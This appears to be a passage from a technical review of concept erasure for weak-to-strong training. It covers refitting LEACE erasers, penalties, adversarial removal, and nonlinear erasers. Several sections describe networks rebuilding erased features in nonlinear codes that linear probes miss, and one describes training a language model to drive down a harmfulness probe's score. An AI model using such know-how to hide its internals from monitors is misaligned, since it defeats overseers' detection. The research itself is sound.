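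Fel and colleagues observed this kind of drift in DINOv2, a pretrained vision model. They fine-tuned it on 2,066 pictures in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, so the model could classify them by either the bird or the background. After ordinary training, it scored only 51.6 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

They then penalised the model for relying on the direction that separated land from water backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose, but when they kept the penalised direction fixed, the model's actual background direction moved away from it. Without a penalty, the background direction barely moved, so the penalty caused the drift.

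An erased concept can also regain influence without any drift. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the output of a frozen BERT model and tested an occupation classifier on the result. Within an occupation, the typical gap between the shares of men and women classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the reduction.

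The activations had not changed, so refitting the same eraser would have had no effect. The eraser had equalised the averages for men and women over the whole dataset but not within each occupation, which probably allowed the new classifier to use gender. An engineer who refits an eraser for supervisor errors should therefore also fit it within each true label.

### The refitting loop

For a student trained on weak labels, the loop has four steps:

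1. Run the trusted examples, on which someone knows both the true and the weak label, through the current student. Record the activations before the eraser acts on them.
2. Update running averages of the mean activation, the covariance matrix, and the covariance between the activations and the supervisor's errors.
3. Recompute the eraser from these averages.
4. Train for *k* steps on weak labels with the new eraser active on every forward pass, then return to step 1.

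Step 1 needs to record activations from before the eraser. Suppose the error has strength 1 in coordinate A, which the current eraser removes, and training has rebuilt it at strength 0.3 in coordinate B. Before the eraser, the covariance with the error is (1, 0.3), and an eraser fitted to that removes both copies. After the eraser, the covariance is (0, 0.3), and a replacement fitted to that would remove the copy in B but let the one in A through again.

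Running averages smooth out sampling noise but make the eraser lag behind the student. In one language-model experiment, Fel and colleagues gave the newest estimate and the previous average equal weight at each refit. An estimate's share of the average therefore fell from one-half to one-sixteenth after three more refits.

The choice of *k* involves a trade-off, which the small linear model from earlier can illustrate. There, a lower layer writes the error into the student's truth coordinate through a weight *w*, and the weak labels contain the error at a strength of 0.5. Suppose each refit removes all the error that has reached the truth coordinate, and only *w* trains. At a learning rate of 0.01, the results are:

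| Steps between refits | Error in the predictions just before a refit | *w* after 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 14.3 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 9.5 |
| 300 | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| Never refitted | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Frequent refits keep the error out of the predictions, but each refit also restores the full reward for relearning it, so training keeps increasing *w*. With refits every 10 steps, the lower layer eventually writes the error almost 30 times as strongly as it would without refits. Removing the eraser at the end of training would let all of that error into the predictions, so the eraser would have to stay in the finished model.

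### Refreshing the direction in real networks

In their main bird experiments, Fel and colleagues recomputed the background direction every 100 steps. They used 128 pictures of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so that everything except the background cancelled out. Penalties at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to between 93 and 97.7 per cent.

They also compared refresh intervals of 50, 500 and 5,000 steps, with ten runs of each. At 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85 to about 95 per cent after the first refresh and stayed there. At longer intervals, the model's use of the background increased again between refreshes, and accuracy dropped further for a while after each one. But every run covered five intervals, so the 50-step runs lasted only 250 steps, while the 5,000-step runs lasted 25,000. The comparison therefore shows that frequent refreshes work at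 first, but not whether they keep working over longer training.

At an intermediate layer, penalties outperformed erasers, reaching 85.9 to 93.8 per cent. LEACE at the same layer hid the background from linear detectors without removing it. Fel and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random water picture above a random land picture, so random guessing scores 0.5. The original background direction scored 0.44 and a newly fitted linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear detectors could identify the background again.

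The penalties probably would not work as well with weak labels. Fel and colleagues prove that, for a linear readout on fixed activations, a penalty of any strength makes the readout ignore the unwanted feature if some readout can ignore it and still fit the labels as well as possible. The bird pictures meet this condition because the bird alone determines the label, but weak labels with systematic errors do not meet it.

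In the small model, let *b* be how much the student uses the error and *c* be how strong the error is in the labels. Adding a penalty of ½λb² gives b = c/(1 + λ). With c = 0.5, *b* is 0.25 at λ = 1 and 0.05 at λ = 9. It doesn't reach zero for any finite λ, and updating the penalised direction does not change this result.

Refitting the direction made little difference when Fel and colleagues penalised sycophancy while training the language model OLMo 3 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training normally made the model more sycophantic. A penalty with a fixed direction and one with a direction refitted every 10 steps both kept sycophancy near its starting level and preserved most of the gains from training. The original direction still detected sycophancy well at the end of one refitted run (AUROC 0.931, compared with 0.981 at the start), so there had been little drift to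 correct. The training data also rewarded sycophancy only indirectly, since a language-model judge found it in fewer than 1 per cent of the examples.

Refitting mattered much more when they tested a method by Libon and colleagues, which trains a language model to lower the score that a harmfulness probe gives its activations. The two models' scores started at about 0.7 and stalled at 0.53 to 0.62 with a fixed probe, but fell to 0.05 to 0.07 within 50 updates when they refitted the probe after every update. However, the models trained with refitting then answered only 36 to 52 per cent of a set of safe questions. Each result comes from a single run.

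### When frequent refits produce a nonlinear code

Fel and colleagues provide a clearer warning from a small residual network in which they refitted a projection at different intervals. The training labels directly rewarded using the unwanted feature, as weak labels reward reproducing the supervisor's errors. The best possible accuracy was 80.6 per cent with the feature and 65.2 per cent without it.

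| | Refit every 20 steps or more | Refit every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for the feature (R²) | 0.90 to 0.93 | at most 0.014 |
| Accuracy just after a new erasure | about 50% | 80% |

When refits were infrequent, the network rebuilt the feature linearly between them. Each new projection removed the rebuilt copy, but also removed some of the wanted features, because the copy shared their direction. When refits were frequent, a linear probe found almost no trace of the feature, yet the network used it as much as before. The network had combined the feature with the wanted ones in a product code, from which a nonlinear probe could recover it almost perfectly (R² = 0.99).

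These figures come from one run. In a similar experiment with five runs, refitting every 20 steps was enough to produce the nonlinear code, so the boundary between the two outcomes depends on the setup. There may be no refitting interval that avoids both outcomes.

Placing the eraser directly before a linear readout stops the network from using the code. But when Fel and colleagues did this and refitted the eraser every 10 steps, accuracy fell to 50 per cent because the repeated projections also destroyed the features they wanted to keep.

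LEACE might do less damage there than an orthogonal projection. Suppose the activations before the eraser are (e, t + re), where *e* is the error, *t* is the truth and *r* is the strength of the rebuilt error. Their covariance with the error is (1, r). An orthogonal projection that removes this direction leaves the existing readout only 1/(1 + r²) of the truth signal, which is half at r = 1 and a fifth at r = 2. LEACE instead uses the clean copy of the error in the first coordinate to subtract the error from the second, leaving (0, t). This works only while the first coordinate still contains that clean copy. Fel and colleagues did not report such a test.

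To check whether a student encodes the erased feature nonlinearly, an engineer can refit the eraser and immediately measure how often the student repeats its supervisor's mistakes on trusted examples that weren't used in the fit. If linear probes can't detect the feature but the student still repeats most of the mistakes, it is probably using a form of the feature that the eraser misses.

### Erasing at every layer

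Later layers can turn hidden information back into a linear feature, so it seems natural to erase at every layer. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues call this "concept scrubbing". They fit an eraser to the input of the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through that layer, and fit the next eraser to the layer's output. They repeat this through the last layer.

The order matters because each eraser changes the activations that later layers receive. If an engineer fitted all the erasers to the unedited model and then applied them together, every eraser after the first would act on activations it was not fitted to. Concept scrubbing also depends on small edits. INLP removes so many dimensions that applying it at several layers makes a language model produce gibberish.

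Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from seven language models. They measured the damage in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an older linear eraser that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates. The random control erased the same number of dimensions at every layer.

| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL |
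|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

A model that predicts from token frequencies alone would score 2.90 on the LLaMA text and 2.66 on the Pythia text. Pythia 12B therefore predicted text worse than this baseline after scrubbing with LEACE. Some damage was inevitable, because predicting the next word requires grammar. The random control shows that removing a few dimensions per layer does little harm by itself. The gap between LEACE and SAL shows how much unnecessary damage a cruder eraser can add.

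A student should need a supervisor-error feature less than it needs grammar, so erasing that feature might harm performance much less than erasing grammatical information. But a feature such as answer length may also have legitimate uses, and erasing it at every layer would prevent all of them.

Belrose and colleagues designed scrubbing for models that are not training and proposed using it during training as future work. In a training student, a weight update in one layer changes the input to every later layer, so each refit has to go through all the layers in order again. Scrubbing every layer would also leave product codes in place, because each eraser is linear. A nonlinear layer could decode such a code and use the result before the next eraser removes it.

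### Adversarial training as continual erasure

Adversarial training, which Jin and colleagues used against dialect bias, updates its detector at every step instead of at intervals. The detector is a classifier called the adversary, and the network is trained to make it fail. If the adversary always found any remaining information about the feature, this training would erase the feature continually, even where it was encoded nonlinearly.

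Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary detects the demographic information that remains in a network. They trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either sentiment or whether a message mentioned another user. The adversary was trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age, with race inferred mainly from dialect. After training on sentiment, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race was 49.0 per cent, about chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same data. Its accuracy was 56.0 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on messages from outside the adversarial training set.

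The pattern held for every task and attribute tested. The table gives the fresh classifier's accuracy; chance is 50 per cent.

| Task and attribute | Trained without an adversary (%) | Trained with an adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of the information about gender. A fresh classifier probably recovers more than the adversary because the network is trained only against the current adversary, which updates in small steps while the activations keep changing. The fresh classifier can train fully on fixed activations.

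Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Using five adversaries at once reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the network could not learn its task. Resetting the adversary's weights every few epochs, the closest match to refitting the eraser periodically, did not help. Elazar and Goldberg also found rarer words in the messages whose writers' race remained easiest to predict, perhaps because the network had few chances to adjust how it represented those words. Supervisor errors on rare kinds of question might persist for the same reason.

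One version of the experiment resembles training on weak labels more closely. Elazar and Goldberg made race correlate with sentiment in the training data, so information about race helped the network fit its labels. A new classifier recovered race with 73.5 per cent accuracy when the network was trained without an adversary, 60.6 per cent with one and 58.6 per cent with five. Using five adversaries also lowered sentiment accuracy from 79.5 to 71.5 per cent. Larger adversaries removed less information than the standard one.

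Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same problem in networks that predict a mouse's age from its gene activity. They used an adversary to try to remove information about sex, tissue and data source, and updated it five times at every training step to keep it strong. A separate logistic regression could still recover a considerable amount of that information, though usually less as they gave the adversary more weight.

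Logistic regression is linear, so it recovered the kind of information that LEACE removes exactly from the data LEACE is fitted to. For linear information, a closed-form refit therefore has an advantage over an adversary, because it finds the best eraser at once instead of approaching it step by step.

Paul and colleagues point out that a network cannot both remove an attribute completely and predict its target as well as possible if the attribute and target are statistically dependent. Weak labels always depend on the supervisor's error, because that error is part of the label. Using an adversary to remove the error would therefore conflict with the training loss throughout training.

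### Erasers that resist nonlinear probes

Researchers have recently tried to remove nonlinear information from activations directly. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) tests erasers against several attackers and reports the strongest attacker's result. The attackers are neural networks with two hidden layers and support vector machines that classify examples by their similarity to other examples.

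Using both kinds of classifier proved important. In one test, the neural networks fell to chance while a support vector machine reached about 80 per cent accuracy. After the researchers compressed the same activations into fewer dimensions, new neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The original activations therefore still contained the information, but in a form that the first networks failed to learn.

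*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes an eraser based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and then reconstructs them. Unlike earlier nonlinear methods, it has theoretical guarantees, which hold under stated conditions on the full population of data. In a test of predicting professions from BERT's activations while hiding gender, it kept more useful information than Obliviator for the same amount of erasure. d_model, a group that trains AI agents to do interpretability research, reports in a 2026 LessWrong post that its agents invented erasers that hide concepts from nonlinear probes better than LEACE does, without changing the activations more.

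Belrose and colleagues note that erasers built for one kind of nonlinear classifier often fail against another. They conjecture that nobody can feasibly stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

Erasure only has to stop the student's own later layers from using the feature, not every possible attacker. But those layers keep training, and these erasers were developed for fixed activations. Refitting a nonlinear eraser would usually mean training another network each time, and that network could lag behind the student, as adversaries can.

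### What refitting costs

Linear refitting takes modest memory and compute. For a student 4,096 dimensions wide, one covariance matrix has about 16.8 million entries and takes 67 MB in 32-bit numbers. Matrices for 32 layers take about 2.1 GB, which is small compared with the memory needed to fine-tune all the weights of such a model. Once the matrices are ready, solving for an eraser for a yes-or-no feature at every layer takes roughly as much arithmetic as running the student on 60 tokens.

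Running the trusted examples through the student takes more computation. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a full training step on the same examples. With 1,000 trusted examples, a batch size of 32 and examples of equal length, refitting every 100 steps adds about 10 per cent to the computation needed for training. Refitting every 10 steps roughly doubles it.

Scrubbing can require a lot of storage. Belrose and colleagues fitted their erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and stored up to 500 GB of activations, so that each layer could start from the edited output of the previous layer. An engineer can avoid storing activations by recomputing the earlier layers for each new eraser, but with 32 layers this takes 528 passes through a layer instead of 32. A small trusted set avoids most of this storage and computation.

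Trusted labels are likely to be the scarcest resource. Belrose and colleagues could label parts of speech automatically, but weak supervision is meant for tasks where reliable labels are hard to get. With *n* trusted examples, the estimated correlation between a coordinate and the supervisor's error is off by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 examples, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. Because of this error, each refit leaves a small remnant of the feature, from which it can regrow.

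The number of mistakes in the trusted set matters even more than the set's size. If the supervisor is wrong on 100 of 1,000 examples, the estimated difference between mistaken and correct examples has a standard error of about 0.11 standard deviations per coordinate, compared with 0.06 if it were wrong on half. Fitting separately within each true label leaves fewer mistakes for each fit, and with 50 in each label, the standard error rises to about 0.15.

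LEACE has another problem when there are fewer trusted examples than dimensions. It can then fit the supervisor's mistakes on those examples perfectly even if they follow no pattern, so the eraser would look flawless on the trusted set but work poorly on other data. An easy partial fix is to estimate the covariance matrix of the activations, which doesn't depend on labels, from the much larger weakly labelled set and use the trusted examples only to estimate the activations' covariance with the error.

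Someone with enough trusted labels to refit an eraser could also use them to train the student directly, correct the supervisor, or decide when to stop training. Refitting the eraser is worthwhile only if it improves the student more than these simpler uses of the labels, and none of the experiments here included that comparison.
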